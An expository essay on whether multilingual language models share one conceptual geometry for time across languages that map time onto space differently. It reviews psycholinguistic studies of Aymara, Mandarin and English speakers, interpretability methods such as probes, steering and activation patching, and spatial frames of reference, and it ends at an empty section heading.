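# Do language models share one conceptual geometry across languages that place time differently in space?

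## The question and the tools for answering it

English speakers look ahead to next year. In Aymara, a language of the Andes, the phrase for next year translates roughly as "back year", and the future lies behind the speaker. When a language or community assigns positions in space to moments in time, linguists call the arrangement a space-time mapping. An English speaker and an Aymara speaker can still agree on the date of a wedding, so they can refer to the same year. Scholars have long disputed whether they also think of that year in the same way.

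Large language models raise a new version of that dispute. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and many of these models learn from dozens of languages. Suppose one model has processed English sentences that put the future in front and Aymara sentences that put it behind. Does it have one concept of next year, or two? A model represents concepts as points and directions in a space of numbers, so the question is about its conceptual geometry, meaning the distances, angles and neighbourhoods among those points and directions.

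### Linguistic relativity

Linguistic relativity is the thesis that the language people speak influences how they think. It is often called the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, after the linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf, although the psychologist Casasanto (2016) points out in *Linguistic relativity* that Whorf never stated a single hypothesis. The strong version holds that language determines thought, which would mean that an Aymara speaker with no other language could not conceive of the future as lying in front. The weak version holds only that language has some influence.

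The philosopher Khalidi (2023) argues in *Language-Thought Processes* that the strong version is greatly exaggerated and the weak one is close to empty, because any remark that is understood influences someone's thoughts. Khalidi proposes instead that a language makes some thoughts easier or likelier without dictating or forbidding any, and that this effect comes from ordinary competence in the language rather than from anything a speaker learns from a particular message. Russian is the standard example. It has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers tell two blues apart more easily when the shades fall on different sides of that boundary. English speakers show no such advantage. The Russian advantage shrinks or disappears when people have to perform a verbal task at the same time, which suggests that they use the words while judging the shades.

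That last detail leads to a narrower claim, which the psychologist Dan Slobin named "thinking for speaking". He proposed that language shapes the thinking people do while they put experience into words, which does not require that they keep thinking differently once they stop talking. English verbs of motion tend to specify manner (run, roll, fly), and Spanish verbs more often specify path (enter, exit), so speakers of the two languages attend to different things when they describe the same scene. *Language as Mind Tools* (Brown and Levinson, 2009) quotes a passage in which Slobin adds that children pick up these habits as they learn their native language.

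It is hard to tell when they have stopped. Casasanto describes an experiment by Kyung-ju Oh in which English and Korean speakers watched videos of people strolling or trudging and later took a surprise memory test. The English speakers remembered more about how the people moved, as one would expect from English verbs. But they may have silently described the videos to themselves. In later studies by other researchers, such differences disappeared when a verbal task kept people from doing so.

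Casasanto and colleagues therefore designed a test whose results silent labelling could not explain. English speakers mostly talk of duration as length (a long night), while Greek speakers more often talk of it as size or amount (a big night). Participants watched lines grow across a screen, or containers fill, and then reproduced the duration. Each of nine durations was paired with each of nine lengths or volumes, so a stimulus's spatial size did not predict its duration. Length distorted the English speakers' estimates but volume barely did, and the reverse was true for Greek speakers. After about twenty minutes of practice with Greek-style metaphors, English speakers showed a volume effect similar in size to that of Greek speakers. This goes beyond thinking for speaking, though the speed of the change also suggests that language was adjusting associations people already had. Casasanto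 notes that infants seem to link duration with both length and size before they can talk.

### Why a language model is an unusual test case

People who say that next year lies ahead also walk forwards, and they reach the place in front of them later. A language model has no body and does not move. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) use the idea of a codebook to explain the difference. In their account, text contains words and the relations among them, so a model can recover which entries are similar and how they combine, but text does not contain what the senses would supply. They compare the model to a person born blind, who learns from talk what animals look like and agrees with sighted people on most points, but agrees least about colour.

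*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) discusses a study by Xu and colleagues in which four models rated about 4,000 words on scales that people had already used. The models' ratings were closest to people's on scales such as pleasantness, less close on the senses, and least close on the involvement of body parts such as the legs and hands. Two of the four models had learned from images as well as text, as many current models do, and those two did better on vision-related scales. But images do not give a model the experience of walking. If a model arranges time from back to front, it learned that arrangement from material people produced, not from its own movement.

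Researchers can also choose which languages a model learns. This allows a controlled test of linguistic relativity that is impossible with people, because nobody can raise the same child twice, once with a second language and once without. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) reports roughly this experiment with 40 small models of identical design. Some learned only English, and others learned English plus one of eight other languages. To compare two models, the researchers rotated one model's space until 3,000 common English words lined up as closely as possible with the other's. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as where "wedding dress" sat between red and white. In all 32 comparisons, adding a second language moved the English concepts more than changing the random starting point did. The shift remained when both models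 had received the same amount of English from separate sets of documents. However, the margin is uncertain for some languages, the models are tiny by current standards, and the contrasts came mainly from research on cultural values rather than time.

Finally, when a model's files are available, a researcher can record every intermediate number it computes, change some of them, and run the same sentence again. A psychologist has to infer what happens in a person's mind between seeing the growing line and clicking the mouse.

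### From tokens to concept directions

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words. The English word "year" is typically one token; a rarer or longer word is split into several. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, called its embedding, and the model starts its processing from these numbers.

The lists then pass through a stack of **layers**. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for examining and altering models, describe each layer as two blocks that add to a running total. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's numbers separately. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, and writing x for the running total on entry to a layer, the total on exit is

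x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x)).

The running total for one token at one layer is its **hidden state**. The word "ahead" starts from the same embedding in "the road ahead" and "the year ahead". After a few layers, attention has added information from "road" in one phrase and from "year" in the other, so the two hidden states differ. A hidden state is a list of numbers, commonly a thousand or more, so it is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

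A **concept direction** is a direction in that space along which some property varies. If each hidden state had only two numbers, and the hidden states averaged (1, 2) for sentences about earlier events and (4, 2) for sentences about later events, subtracting the first average from the second would give (3, 0), an arrow from "earlier" to "later". Researchers use the same subtraction on real models. The red–white contrast of Mukherjee and colleagues is such a direction, and a concept's position on it is how far along the arrow its hidden state lies.

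### Reading a state and changing it

A **linear probe** is a simple model that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. To probe for past and future, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the language model, saves the hidden states at one layer, fits the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. In the two-number example, the probe would only have to check whether the first number exceeds 2.5.

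A high probe score shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it, as both Zhang and colleagues and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warn. The probe may even have learned the task from its own training examples, so careful studies also test it on control tasks. With space-time mappings, a probe may also detect a spatial word rather than how the model represents time. The Aymara phrase, for example, contains the word for "back", so a probe that finds "back" in the hidden states may have found only that word.

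The gap between having information and using it has a rough parallel in people, and it also appears in models' behaviour. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice" and sorted the answers into kinds, including bodily experience, emotion and word association. No model's pattern correlated with the human one above 0.38, whereas two groups of people would correlate above 0.9. When the researchers instead named the dimensions and asked for ratings, the best model came within about 0.1 of human agreement. The models could report the dimensions on request but did not draw on them as people do when answering freely.

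To test whether a model uses a concept direction, a researcher has to intervene. **Steering** adds the direction to hidden states while the model runs. If z is the hidden state, v the direction and α the strength, the new state is z + αv. For example, adding (3, 0) to the "earlier" state (1, 2) produces (4, 2). If the model now continues a story with "tomorrow" where it had written "yesterday", its later layers respond to that direction. It is less certain that they rely on it when the model runs normally, because a large α can create a state that no real sentence would produce. Steering also assumes that the concept lies along a straight line, and a direction that mixes "later" with another concept, such as "formal", will change both.

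**Activation patching** replaces a model's hidden state with one from another run. In the best-known version, which Zhang and colleagues recount, the model first processes "The Space Needle is in" and predicts "Seattle". On a second run, the researchers scramble the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the model no longer predicts "Seattle". They then copy hidden states from the intact run into the scrambled one, one token and one layer at a time. If copying a single state restores "Seattle", that state carried the information the prediction needed. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's score, but it takes much more computation because every replacement requires another run. The result also depends on which two inputs the researcher chose to contrast.

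Patching one part of a model at a time also cannot detect some interactions between parts. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) consider two parts, A and B, with outputs a and b. A feeds B, and unless B is patched, b = ma + c. Patching A moves both outputs, but only along that line. Patching B leaves a at its normal value, a₀. Any theory of the mechanism could therefore include the extra term (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) without changing its predictions for these experiments, because at least one factor is zero in every state they reach. Testing whether the term exists requires patching both parts together.

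In real models, patching one part at a time is only partly blind to interactions. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, the interaction that the formula picks out was more than ten times as visible when the parts were patched jointly as when they were patched separately. The interaction can still be small. In one well-studied mechanism of the older model GPT-2 small, a direct test found that changing the upstream part altered the downstream part's effect by a median of only 2.62 per cent. If one part of a model tracks the language and another tracks the time, an Aymara-style mapping could depend on the two in combination, and patching each alone might miss it.

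All these methods need a candidate to test. Single numbers in a hidden state are poor candidates because models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by packing them into overlapping directions, so one number may respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few items, called **sparse features**, from a much larger dictionary. The dictionary commonly has 16 to 128 times as many items as the hidden state has numbers. A feature that promotes the tokens "food" and "Food" appears to represent food.

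Without an intervention, we can say only that a feature looks like it represents a concept, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such features as candidates. Chlapanis and colleagues did intervene. They found features in two models that tracked dimensions such as the social one, and steering along them produced more answers of the matching kind. The dictionary can also misrepresent the state it re-describes, and Zhang and colleagues warn that broad, frequent features tend to crowd out specific, rare ones. A feature peculiar to Aymara could be lost this way, since models see little Aymara text.

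### Three candidate answers

The simplest answer is **one shared geometry**, in which "next year" has the same position relative to other concepts in every language, and English and Aymara differ only where the model takes words in and puts words out. A "later" direction computed from English sentences should then steer Aymara sentences equally well, and it should have no association with front or back.

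The opposite view is that the model has **separate geometries**, one for each language, and has learned to translate between them. If so, the English direction has no sensible effect in Aymara.

An intermediate possibility is **a shared core with language-specific attachments**. Both languages would share the order of earlier and later, but English would link "later" to the front and Aymara would link it to the back. The English direction would still work in Aymara, but pushing along it would favour words for "behind" instead of "ahead". Casasanto gives a similar account of people, in which everyone starts with a common set of links between time and space, and each language strengthens some and weakens others. Psychologists have long had a similar debate about whether bilinguals have one store of concepts behind both languages or two networks of words.

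Earlier work on models, as *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) summarises it, has found both language-neutral and language-specific states, which makes the two extreme answers hard to hold in a pure form. The *Double Trouble* result tells against sealed compartments too, since a second language reached into the English one. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, gives the mixed answer a definite formula. For 101 basic concepts in 135 languages, Mathewson split each hidden state of a translation model into four parts:

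overall average + concept + language shift + remainder.

For words entered on their own, the concept accounted for 44.7 per cent of the variation and the language shift for 25.7 per cent. The large common part supports the idea of a shared core. But the language shift moves every concept in a language by the same amount, so it cannot link next year to the back in Aymara and to the front in English. Any such link would have to be in the remaining 30 per cent or so, which also contains the noise. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026) also caution in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* that even if languages share basic meanings, they may not share the relations among them.

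The layer at which an attachment appears also matters. If "behind" is attached to the future in Aymara only in the last layers, where the model selects its next word, that would be the counterpart of Slobin's "thinking for speaking". An attachment in the middle layers that changed what the model inferred about the order of events would come closer to what Whorf's defenders have claimed about people.

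## Aymara, Mandarin and English: how languages place time in space

English speakers put the future in front of them when they say "the weeks ahead". When they say "the day before the wedding", they put the earlier day in front, because "before" is an old word for "in front of" and keeps that sense in "she stood before the judge". "Ahead" can mean later or earlier. The linguist Moore, in *Ego-perspective and field-based frames of reference*, quotes a newspaper headline, "Cooler air, less fire peril ahead", where it means later than now, and a radio report about polls "ahead of next month's elections", where it means earlier than the elections.

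The headline concerns **deictic time**, which places events in the past, present or future relative to the speaker's now. The report on the polls concerns **sequence time**, which orders events as earlier or later than one another, whatever the present moment is. A wedding is at first in the future and then in the past, but it is always earlier than its first anniversary. Philosophers draw the same distinction between the A-series and the B-series.

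Moore traces the two meanings of "front" to two ordinary experiences. Someone walking along a road has not yet reached the places in front, so in deictic time "front" comes to mean future. Moore calls this an ego-perspective frame of reference because the coordinate system depends on the speaker's position and direction. In a queue, whoever is farther forward reaches the counter first, so "front" comes to mean earlier, and Monday is in front of Tuesday. Moore calls this kind of frame field-based because the direction belongs to the queue as a whole, regardless of who is looking at it or from where.

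In a field-based frame, "in front of" works the way an order of events requires. If Monday is in front of Tuesday and Tuesday is in front of Wednesday, then Monday is in front of Wednesday, and Wednesday is behind Monday. These inferences are not valid when each body has its own front. Suppose Ana and Ben face each other and Carl stands behind Ben. Carl is in front of Ana, and Ana is in front of Ben, but Carl is not in front of Ben.

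A language can therefore use its word for "front" to mean "earlier" without its speakers facing the past. In Japanese, a sentence with the word *mae*, "front", translates word for word as "we have played at front" and means "we have played before". The sentence places the past in front of the present moment, yet a Japanese speaker could suitably gesture backwards while saying it. The direction reverses when speakers mention their own bodies, so "Christmas is now in front of the eye" means that Christmas is coming soon. Moore lists the same link between front and earlier in Latin, Albanian, Tamil, Mandarin and Maori. Some scholars have reported that speakers of Maori, Malagasy and Toba face the past, but Moore considers the linguistic evidence unconvincing. A shared word for "front" and "earlier" could simply describe the order of events, like positions in a queue.

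### Aymara

In Aymara, *nayra* means eye, sight or front, and *qhipa* means back or behind. *Nayra mara*, "front year", is last year. *Qhipa uru*, "behind day", can be the next day in a story or some day in the speaker's own future. These phrases alone do not show whether Aymara speakers face the past or the future. Last year could be the "front year" because it is ahead of this year in a queue of years, as in Japanese.

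Núñez and Sweetser (2006), in *With the Future Behind Them*, therefore studied gesture, because pointing has a direction relative to the speaker's body and a phrase such as "front year" does not. They videotaped about twenty hours of conversation with some 30 Aymara adults in northern Chile, whose fluency in Spanish varied widely. Speakers pointed forwards when they talked about the past and backwards when they talked about the future. They also used distance to distinguish times, pointing down at a spot farther in front of them for last year and a nearer one for this year. If the years merely formed a queue that the speaker was viewing from outside, or facing the other way, there would be no reason for the gestures to line up with the speaker's own front.

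The pattern was strongest among older people who spoke little Spanish. Younger people who were fluent in Spanish tended to gesture with the future in front, as Spanish speakers do. This fits the idea that learning Spanish changes the mapping, but the younger people probably also had different schooling and a different way of life. Language and culture are also hard to separate because, as Moore notes, much of the recorded speech was in Castellano Andino, a creole with Spanish vocabulary that seems to have absorbed features of Aymara. If people place the past in front while using mostly Spanish words, the habit does not depend on saying *nayra* at that moment.

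Núñez and Sweetser argue that Aymara speakers place the past in front of them because they have already seen it, and the unseen future behind them, out of sight. Many languages describe knowing as seeing, as in "I see what you mean", and Aymara uses one word for eye and front. They consider this link between knowing and seeing necessary but not sufficient to explain the mapping.

Moore points out that vision does not explain why Aymara gestures separate the present from the past, since people have seen both. Vision also does not explain why older events should lie farther away. A path does, because places along it lie at different distances. Moore proposes that Aymara speakers take a place in a queue of times and face the way it faces, and that vision explains only why they look in that direction. Earlier times are in front of later ones in the queue, and now is one of those times, so the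 past is in front of anyone standing at now.

On this account the Aymara system is closely related to more familiar ones. Japanese speakers have the same queue of events but face away from its front. Moore's evidence includes an Aymara sentence about a woman who goes ahead with some helpers, whose second half can mean either that her husband will go behind her or that he will go later. *Nayra* is also the word for "first". Its use for east offers indirect support. Moore cites a woman who, while facing north, pointed in front of her body to indicate houses to the east, so Aymara speakers do sometimes align their bodies with a direction fixed by the world. These facts fit the proposal but do not rule out that the Aymara view of the past arose separately, so it remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the best-documented exception among human mappings differs from the familiar ones in which way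 the speaker faces, not in the order of events.

### Mandarin

Mandarin speakers use *qián*, "front", for both the past and the future. *Qiántiān*, "front day", is the day before yesterday, and *hòutiān*, "back day", is the day after tomorrow, but *qiánjǐng* means a future prospect. Linguists disagree about which way this means Mandarin speakers face in time. Some hold that speakers always face the future and that "front day" describes only a day's place in a sequence. Others hold that speakers face the past, and still others that they can face either way.

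In *Which Is in Front of Chinese People, Past or Future?*, Gu, Zheng and Swerts (2019) studied the gestures of 34 Mandarin speakers in Rizhao as they explained lists of words to a listener, supposedly as a memory test. Some of the words were about time. Of the 104 gestures the speakers made along the front-back axis, about 51 per cent put the future in front and 49 per cent put the past in front. Speakers used this axis in nearly half of their gestures with expressions containing "front" or "back", but in only 14 per cent of those with other time words. They were also especially likely to gesture forwards for the past when the expression put the past in front. Mandarin speakers therefore seem to have two orientations, and the wording of an expression helps determine which one they use.

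Mandarin speakers also describe time vertically. *Shàng ge yuè*, "up month", is last month, and *xià ge yuè*, "down month", is next month. English has a few vertical expressions, such as handing knowledge down to the next generation, but speakers use them less often and less systematically. In a 2007 count by the psychologist Jenn-Yeu Chen, 36 per cent of Mandarin's spatial metaphors for time were vertical.

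In 2001 the psychologist Lera Boroditsky reported that Mandarin speakers also think of time vertically, a claim that became controversial. Mandarin-English bilinguals and native English speakers looked at pictures arranged horizontally or vertically, then answered questions in English about which of two times came earlier. The vertical pictures gave the Mandarin speakers an advantage. Other researchers got inconsistent results with the task, and in 2007 two separate studies, one by Chen and one by January and Kako, failed to reproduce the original finding. Boroditsky and colleagues later described limitations of the task and switched to other tasks.

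*How Linguistic and Cultural Forces Shape Conceptions of Time* (Fuhrman, McCormick and colleagues, 2011) reports two of those. In the first, 59 English-speaking students at Stanford and 75 Mandarin-speaking students in Shanghai saw a picture of the middle of a process, such as a half-peeled banana, and then a second picture, showing either the whole banana or the empty peel. They pressed one key if the second picture showed an earlier stage and another if it showed a later one. The keys were marked with colours instead of words, and the keypad could be turned so that "earlier" was on the left in one block of trials and on top, or nearer the body, in another. If people picture time as running downwards, they should answer faster when the "earlier" key is on top.

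| Position of the "earlier" key | English speakers, mean response (ms) | Mandarin speakers, mean response (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 936 | 1,675 |
| Right | 1,045 | 1,793 |
| Top | 974 | 1,609 |
| Bottom | 993 | 1,853 |
| Near | 1,015 | 1,745 |
| Far | 983 | 1,666 |

Mandarin speakers were 244 milliseconds faster with "earlier" on top than with "earlier" at the bottom. For English speakers the gap was 19 milliseconds, which was not statistically significant. Both groups were faster with "earlier" on the left, though among Mandarin speakers the difference was not reliable across participants. The Shanghai students were slower throughout, probably because they had less practice with psychology experiments, so the useful comparison is between rows within each column.

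Chinese used to be written in vertical columns, which might have produced the same result without metaphor. But all of the Shanghai students reported reading and writing in horizontal rows from left to right, so vertical text is an unlikely explanation for this group. People can still see vertical layouts elsewhere, such as in calendars.

The near and far keys produced no clear pattern in either group. Fuhrman and colleagues suggest this may be because both keys were in front of the participant, whereas the metaphors contrast front with behind. They also suggest that the front-back axis may matter more for deictic time, while most of the pictures, such as those of a banana and its peel, showed sequences unconnected to the participant's present.

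### People who speak both languages

In Fuhrman and colleagues' second, simpler task, an experimenter pointed to a spot in the air in front of the participant's chest and asked, for example, where yesterday and tomorrow would go if this spot were today. None of the questions contained spatial words. The arrangements ran downwards 2 per cent of the time among English speakers who knew no Mandarin, 13 per cent among bilinguals with good Mandarin who were tested in English, 39 per cent among bilinguals tested in Mandarin in California, and 33 per cent among a small group in Taiwan.

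Among the 377 participants, those who knew Mandarin better arranged time downwards more often, as did those tested in Mandarin. Each association held after the researchers controlled for the other factor. This suggests that knowing a language has a lasting effect and that using it has a temporary one. Experience of reading vertical text made no measurable difference. A weakness in the evidence for the temporary effect is that different people took the test in each language. Those tested in English were mostly around student age. The researchers recruited most of those tested in Mandarin outside a library and a supermarket, and they were on average over ten years older.

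Sun, in *The effect of language and spatial information on the perception of time*, tested Mandarin-English bilinguals in both languages, at least a week apart. Participants saw words on a screen and pointed in whatever direction seemed right, including behind them. English speakers who knew no Mandarin strongly associated the future with the front and the past with the back, while speakers who knew little besides Mandarin mostly placed the future behind them. The bilinguals fell between these two groups and shifted towards the Mandarin pattern when they used Mandarin. In English they placed the future in front and the past behind, but less strongly than the English speakers did. In Mandarin they still placed the past behind them but had no clear preference for where to place the future.

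Sun's results can show at most a tendency, because each group had only ten people. Many of the Mandarin time words also contained "front" or "back", so participants may have simply pointed in the direction named in the word. Linear probes have the same problem, since they may detect the spatial term in a time word rather than how the model represents time.

A comparison among deaf people in China comes closer to isolating the effect of language. According to Gu and colleagues, front-back signs for time in Chinese Sign Language always place the future in front. In an earlier study by the same researchers, deaf signers who were more proficient in written Mandarin were more likely to place the past in front. These signers lived in the same country and shared a sign language, so a general difference between Chinese and Western culture cannot explain the variation among them. However, the more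 proficient readers may also have differed from the others in education or other ways.

### Whether language is the cause

English speakers arrange time from left to right, even though they don't call next week "the week to the right". Hebrew speakers, who read from right to left, tend to arrange time from right to left. Evidently, people can get a direction for time from their writing system, or from the habits of page-turning and chart-making that come with it, even when their spoken metaphors don't include that direction.

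Moroccans tend to place time in space differently from how their spoken metaphors describe it. In Arabic, as in Spanish, the future is ahead and the past is behind. De la Fuente, Santiago and colleagues (2014), in *When You Think About It, Your Past Is in Front of You*, asked Moroccan and Spanish participants to place things connected with yesterday and tomorrow in front of or behind a figure in a diagram. The Spaniards mostly put the future in front, while the Moroccans mostly put the past there. If spoken metaphors determined how people arranged time, the two groups should have agreed.

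The researchers explain the difference with the **temporal-focus hypothesis**, which holds that people put whatever they pay most attention to in front of them, as they would an object they wanted to look at. Moroccan participants valued tradition and older generations more than Spanish participants did, which would explain why they placed the past in front. Morocco and Spain differ in many other ways, however, so comparing them cannot establish the hypothesis. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore also tried to change people's focus directly, by assigning some Spanish students to write about their future, such as their old age, and others to write about their past, such as their childhood. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Focusing on the Past or Future Shapes Spatial Perception of Time*, nearly all of the first group then placed the future in front, while close to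 half of the second group placed the past in front. One writing exercise thus reversed the mapping for many students who shared the same language and culture.

Evidence for the temporal focus hypothesis has since been mixed. Gu and colleagues compared their Chinese participants with the Moroccans and Spaniards of earlier studies, and the differences between the groups strongly supported it. Within the Chinese sample, though, they found no evidence that people who cared more about the past were more likely to place it in front of them. The wording of the time expression did affect where these participants placed past and future, even after the researchers controlled for age and attitudes to time. Averages for three countries can fit the hypothesis for many reasons, so the lack of a relationship among individuals is a problem for temporal focus as a general explanation. The writing experiment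 still shows that attention can change where people place past and future, but attention may matter less in Mandarin, which already has expressions for both orientations.

In *The Immediate and Chronic Influence of Spatio-Temporal Metaphors on the Mental Representations*, Lai and Boroditsky (2013) gave Mandarin speakers the pointing task and varied the metaphors in the questions. Vertical metaphors led to more vertical arrangements, with earlier events above later ones. Front-back metaphors led to more front-back arrangements, but participants were as likely to put the past farther in front as the future. This lack of a preferred direction is consistent with the evenly divided gestures that Gu and colleagues recorded in Rizhao.

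These participants had known the metaphors all their lives, so the experiment shows only that a phrase can call up an existing arrangement. To show that language can create one, researchers have to teach people a new metaphor. In *New Space-Time Metaphors Foster New Nonlinguistic Representations* (2017), Hendricks and Boroditsky taught some English speakers to say that breakfast is above dinner and others to say that it is below. Afterwards, each group showed a vertical association that matched its new metaphor, in a task that required no language. The association survived when participants performed a verbal task at the same time, so they were probably not just repeating the phrases to themselves. The result resembles Casasanto's with Greek-style metaphors for duration.

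The experiments rule out the strong version of linguistic relativity for the front-back axis, because Moroccans can picture the past in front of them even though their language puts it behind. They also count against the claim that metaphors merely reflect how people already think, since English speakers acquired a new vertical association just from a way of talking. It is still uncertain how much of the difference between communities comes from metaphor rather than from writing, attention and upbringing. Mandarin's vertical axis is the best evidence for metaphor, because the researchers measured experience of vertical text and found that it did not predict the result.

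If an essay about childhood or a little practice with a metaphor can quickly change the direction in which someone pictures time, their concept of the future is unlikely to have been built around one direction. This fits Casasanto's view that a language strengthens some links between time and space and weakens others.

### Order without a fixed direction

Communities differ in the axis along which they arrange time and in the direction time runs along it. An English speaker may use a line from left to right, a Mandarin speaker one from top to bottom, and some communities arrange time by compass direction or the slope of the land. An Aymara elder and a Spanish speaker use the same axis, but time runs in opposite directions along it. The order of events stays the same in every case. Lunch is between breakfast and dinner whether the line is horizontal or vertical, and whichever end it is viewed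 from.

The experiments with English and Mandarin speakers give no sign that the order itself differs. In the banana task, the position of the keys affected how quickly people answered but had no reliable effect on how often they were right. English speakers answered correctly between 93 and 95 per cent of the time in every key arrangement, and Mandarin speakers between 87 and 91 per cent. In the pointing task, only 0.3 per cent of the arrangements did not form a line. But these tasks were poorly suited to revealing a different order, since the experimenters had decided in advance which picture was earlier, and their order would be obvious to speakers of either language.

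Order and direction are easier to separate in children, because the two can appear at different ages. Jiang and Gu (2024), in *Understanding Time in Children's Mind*, told Mandarin-speaking preschoolers short stories, such as one about an egg that cracks and a chick that comes out. The children then chose between a card with the pictures in order and a card with them jumbled. In another trial, they chose between two ordered cards that ran in opposite directions. Four-year-olds already preferred ordered cards on the left-right and vertical axes, and they preferred the adult directions, left to right and top to bottom.

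The results differed on the front-back axis. Five-year-olds chose the ordered card 74 per cent of the time, but only 47 per cent chose to have the earliest event in front, which is no different from guessing. As a group, they preferred the events in order but had no preference for which way the order ran. Individual children might have had firm preferences that cancelled out, and hearing the story in order just beforehand may have encouraged them to choose an ordered card. Still, the result fits the idea that children grasp the sequence first and then learn its direction from their language, which uses both directions on this axis.

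Some communities may not use space for time at all. *Age and Language Effects on Temporal Cognition in Chinese and English* cites research in which Chris Sinha and colleagues reported no spatial mapping for relations in time and no numerical calendar in Amondawa, a language of Brazil. Vera Sinha found no spatial metaphors for time in three indigenous Brazilian languages, and no sign that their speakers picture a timeline. These languages have rich vocabularies for intervals of time, which speakers define by events rather than by clocks or dates.

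## Absolute frames of reference in space and time

In most arrangements of time described so far, the directions depend on which way a person is facing. When an Aymara speaker turns from north to south, the direction of the past turns too. But some communities describe even small objects on a table by compass direction or by the slope of the land, and those directions don't change when the speaker turns. If people picture time with the spatial directions they use most, these communities should lay time out across the landscape, and some of them do.

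### One cup, three descriptions

A frame of reference is the coordinate system a speaker uses to say where something is. Shusterman and Li note in *A framework for work on frames of reference* that researchers classify these systems in several ways. The linguist Stephen Levinson distinguishes three kinds.

Suppose a car faces north, with a cup on the ground just beyond its front bumper. Dina is west of the car and looks east at it. In the **relative** frame, she uses her own left and right, and the cup is to the left of the car. In the **intrinsic** frame, she uses the car's own parts, and the cup is in front of the car. In the **absolute** frame, she uses a direction fixed by the world, and the cup is north of the car. All three descriptions are true, but each would become false under different conditions.

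| What changes | "Left of the car" | "In front of the car" | "North of the car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina walks round and looks from the other side | false | true | true |
| The car turns to face south and the cup stays | true | false | true |
| The car and the cup make a half-turn together | false | true | false |
| Dina, the car and the cup are all on a ferry, which makes a half-turn | true | true | false |

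An absolute frame can use the slope of the land instead of compass directions. In Tenejapa, in southern Mexico, the land slopes down from south to north, and speakers of the Mayan language Tzeltal use "uphill" for south and "downhill" for north, even on level floors. A third term, meaning "across the slope", covers both east and west. *Time and Space in Tzeltal* gives the example of a machete standing "downhillwards of the doorway". Tzeltal speakers also use the intrinsic frame, as in "at the car's front", but they do not systematically use left and right in a relative frame.

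Speakers who rely on absolute directions have to keep track of them all the time, and they remember events in those terms. Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, has no words for left and right as directions. Discover's *How Absolute Space and Sense of Direction Affect Different Languages* describes a Guugu Yimithirr man whom researchers filmed twice, years apart, telling how his boat overturned among sharks. He faced a different direction in each film, but both times his gestures showed him jumping off to the west and his companion to the east.

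### The rotation task

In the 1990s Levinson and the anthropologist Penelope Brown designed an experiment to find out whether people also remember in the frame they speak in. A participant stands at a table and memorises a row of three toy animals that all face north, which is to the participant's right. The experimenter takes the animals away and, after a short delay, leads the participant to a second table, where the participant faces the opposite way. The participant must then set out the animals "in the same way as before". Facing the animals right again preserves the relative arrangement, while facing them north, which is now to the participant's left, preserves the absolute one.

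Most Tzeltal speakers kept the compass direction, and most Dutch speakers kept left and right. Speakers of other languages also tended to rebuild the row using the frame they used in speech. Levinson and his colleagues concluded that people's language habits shape their spatial memory.

In *Turning the tables*, Li and Gleitman (2002) objected that the match does not show which came first. People might talk about uphill and downhill because they already think that way, or living on a hillside might explain both. To separate language from surroundings, Li and Gleitman tested monolingual English speakers and varied the landmarks. The speakers produced both the "Dutch" and the "Tzeltal" solutions, depending on the landmarks. Li and Gleitman noted that infants and laboratory animals, which have no language, also change strategy according to which landmarks are available and useful.

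In *Returning the tables*, Levinson, Kita and colleagues (2002) replied that this experiment conflated two frames of reference. Someone who makes the animals face a landmark on or near the table is using the landmark's position, not keeping track of north. English speakers routinely use landmarks and object parts, so their doing so in a memory task is consistent with Levinson's account.

Another objection is that the instruction "the same way" is ambiguous, and participants may interpret it by considering how people around them usually talk. The result would then reflect how they understood the question rather than how they stored the scene. In 2011 Li, Gleitman and two colleagues gave Tzeltal speakers tasks with a single right answer. In one, participants memorised a card with two coloured dots, carried it in a closed box to a second table while making a half-turn, and picked out a card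 that matched its orientation. Participants who let the box turn with them did slightly better than those who kept it aligned with the room, so Tzeltal speakers can evidently solve problems that depend on the body.

Bohnemeyer and Levinson, in *Framing Whorf*, accept that conclusion but deny that it contradicts the earlier work. A participant could solve the box task by remembering which dot was near which hand. That uses the intrinsic frame of the participant's own body, for which Tzeltal has ordinary expressions such as "near my left hand". It does not require projecting left and right onto a separate object, which Tzeltal speakers don't do when they talk. Keeping track of one's hands while turning is also easier than keeping track of the room. Finally, because the box task has one right answer, it measures what people can do rather than what they do when left to choose, which the animal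 task measures.

Two results that Bohnemeyer and Levinson cite are harder to explain by an ambiguous instruction. In one, participants had to tell a shape from its mirror image, which requires left and right. Dutch speakers did so reliably. Of 16 Tzeltal speakers, only one learned to do it, and 13 still accepted mirror images after explicit training. In the other, Daniel Haun and colleagues studied speakers of Dutch and of Hai||om, a Namibian language in which absolute directions dominate. They tried to train each group to use the other's system and failed. When they increased the array from three objects to eight, the Hai||om speakers preferred absolute directions more strongly.

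People learn in training what the experimenter wants, so a misunderstood question cannot easily explain these failures. Schooling might explain some of them, since anyone who learns the Latin alphabet has to tell b from d. Tzeltal speakers' errors also hint at an effect of language. According to *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests*, they make more mistakes on spatial tasks that run from east to west, the axis whose two ends their language does not distinguish. But the slope of the land does not distinguish those ends either, so researchers who compare a hillside village with a Dutch town cannot fully separate the effect of language from the effect of place.

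### Time across the landscape

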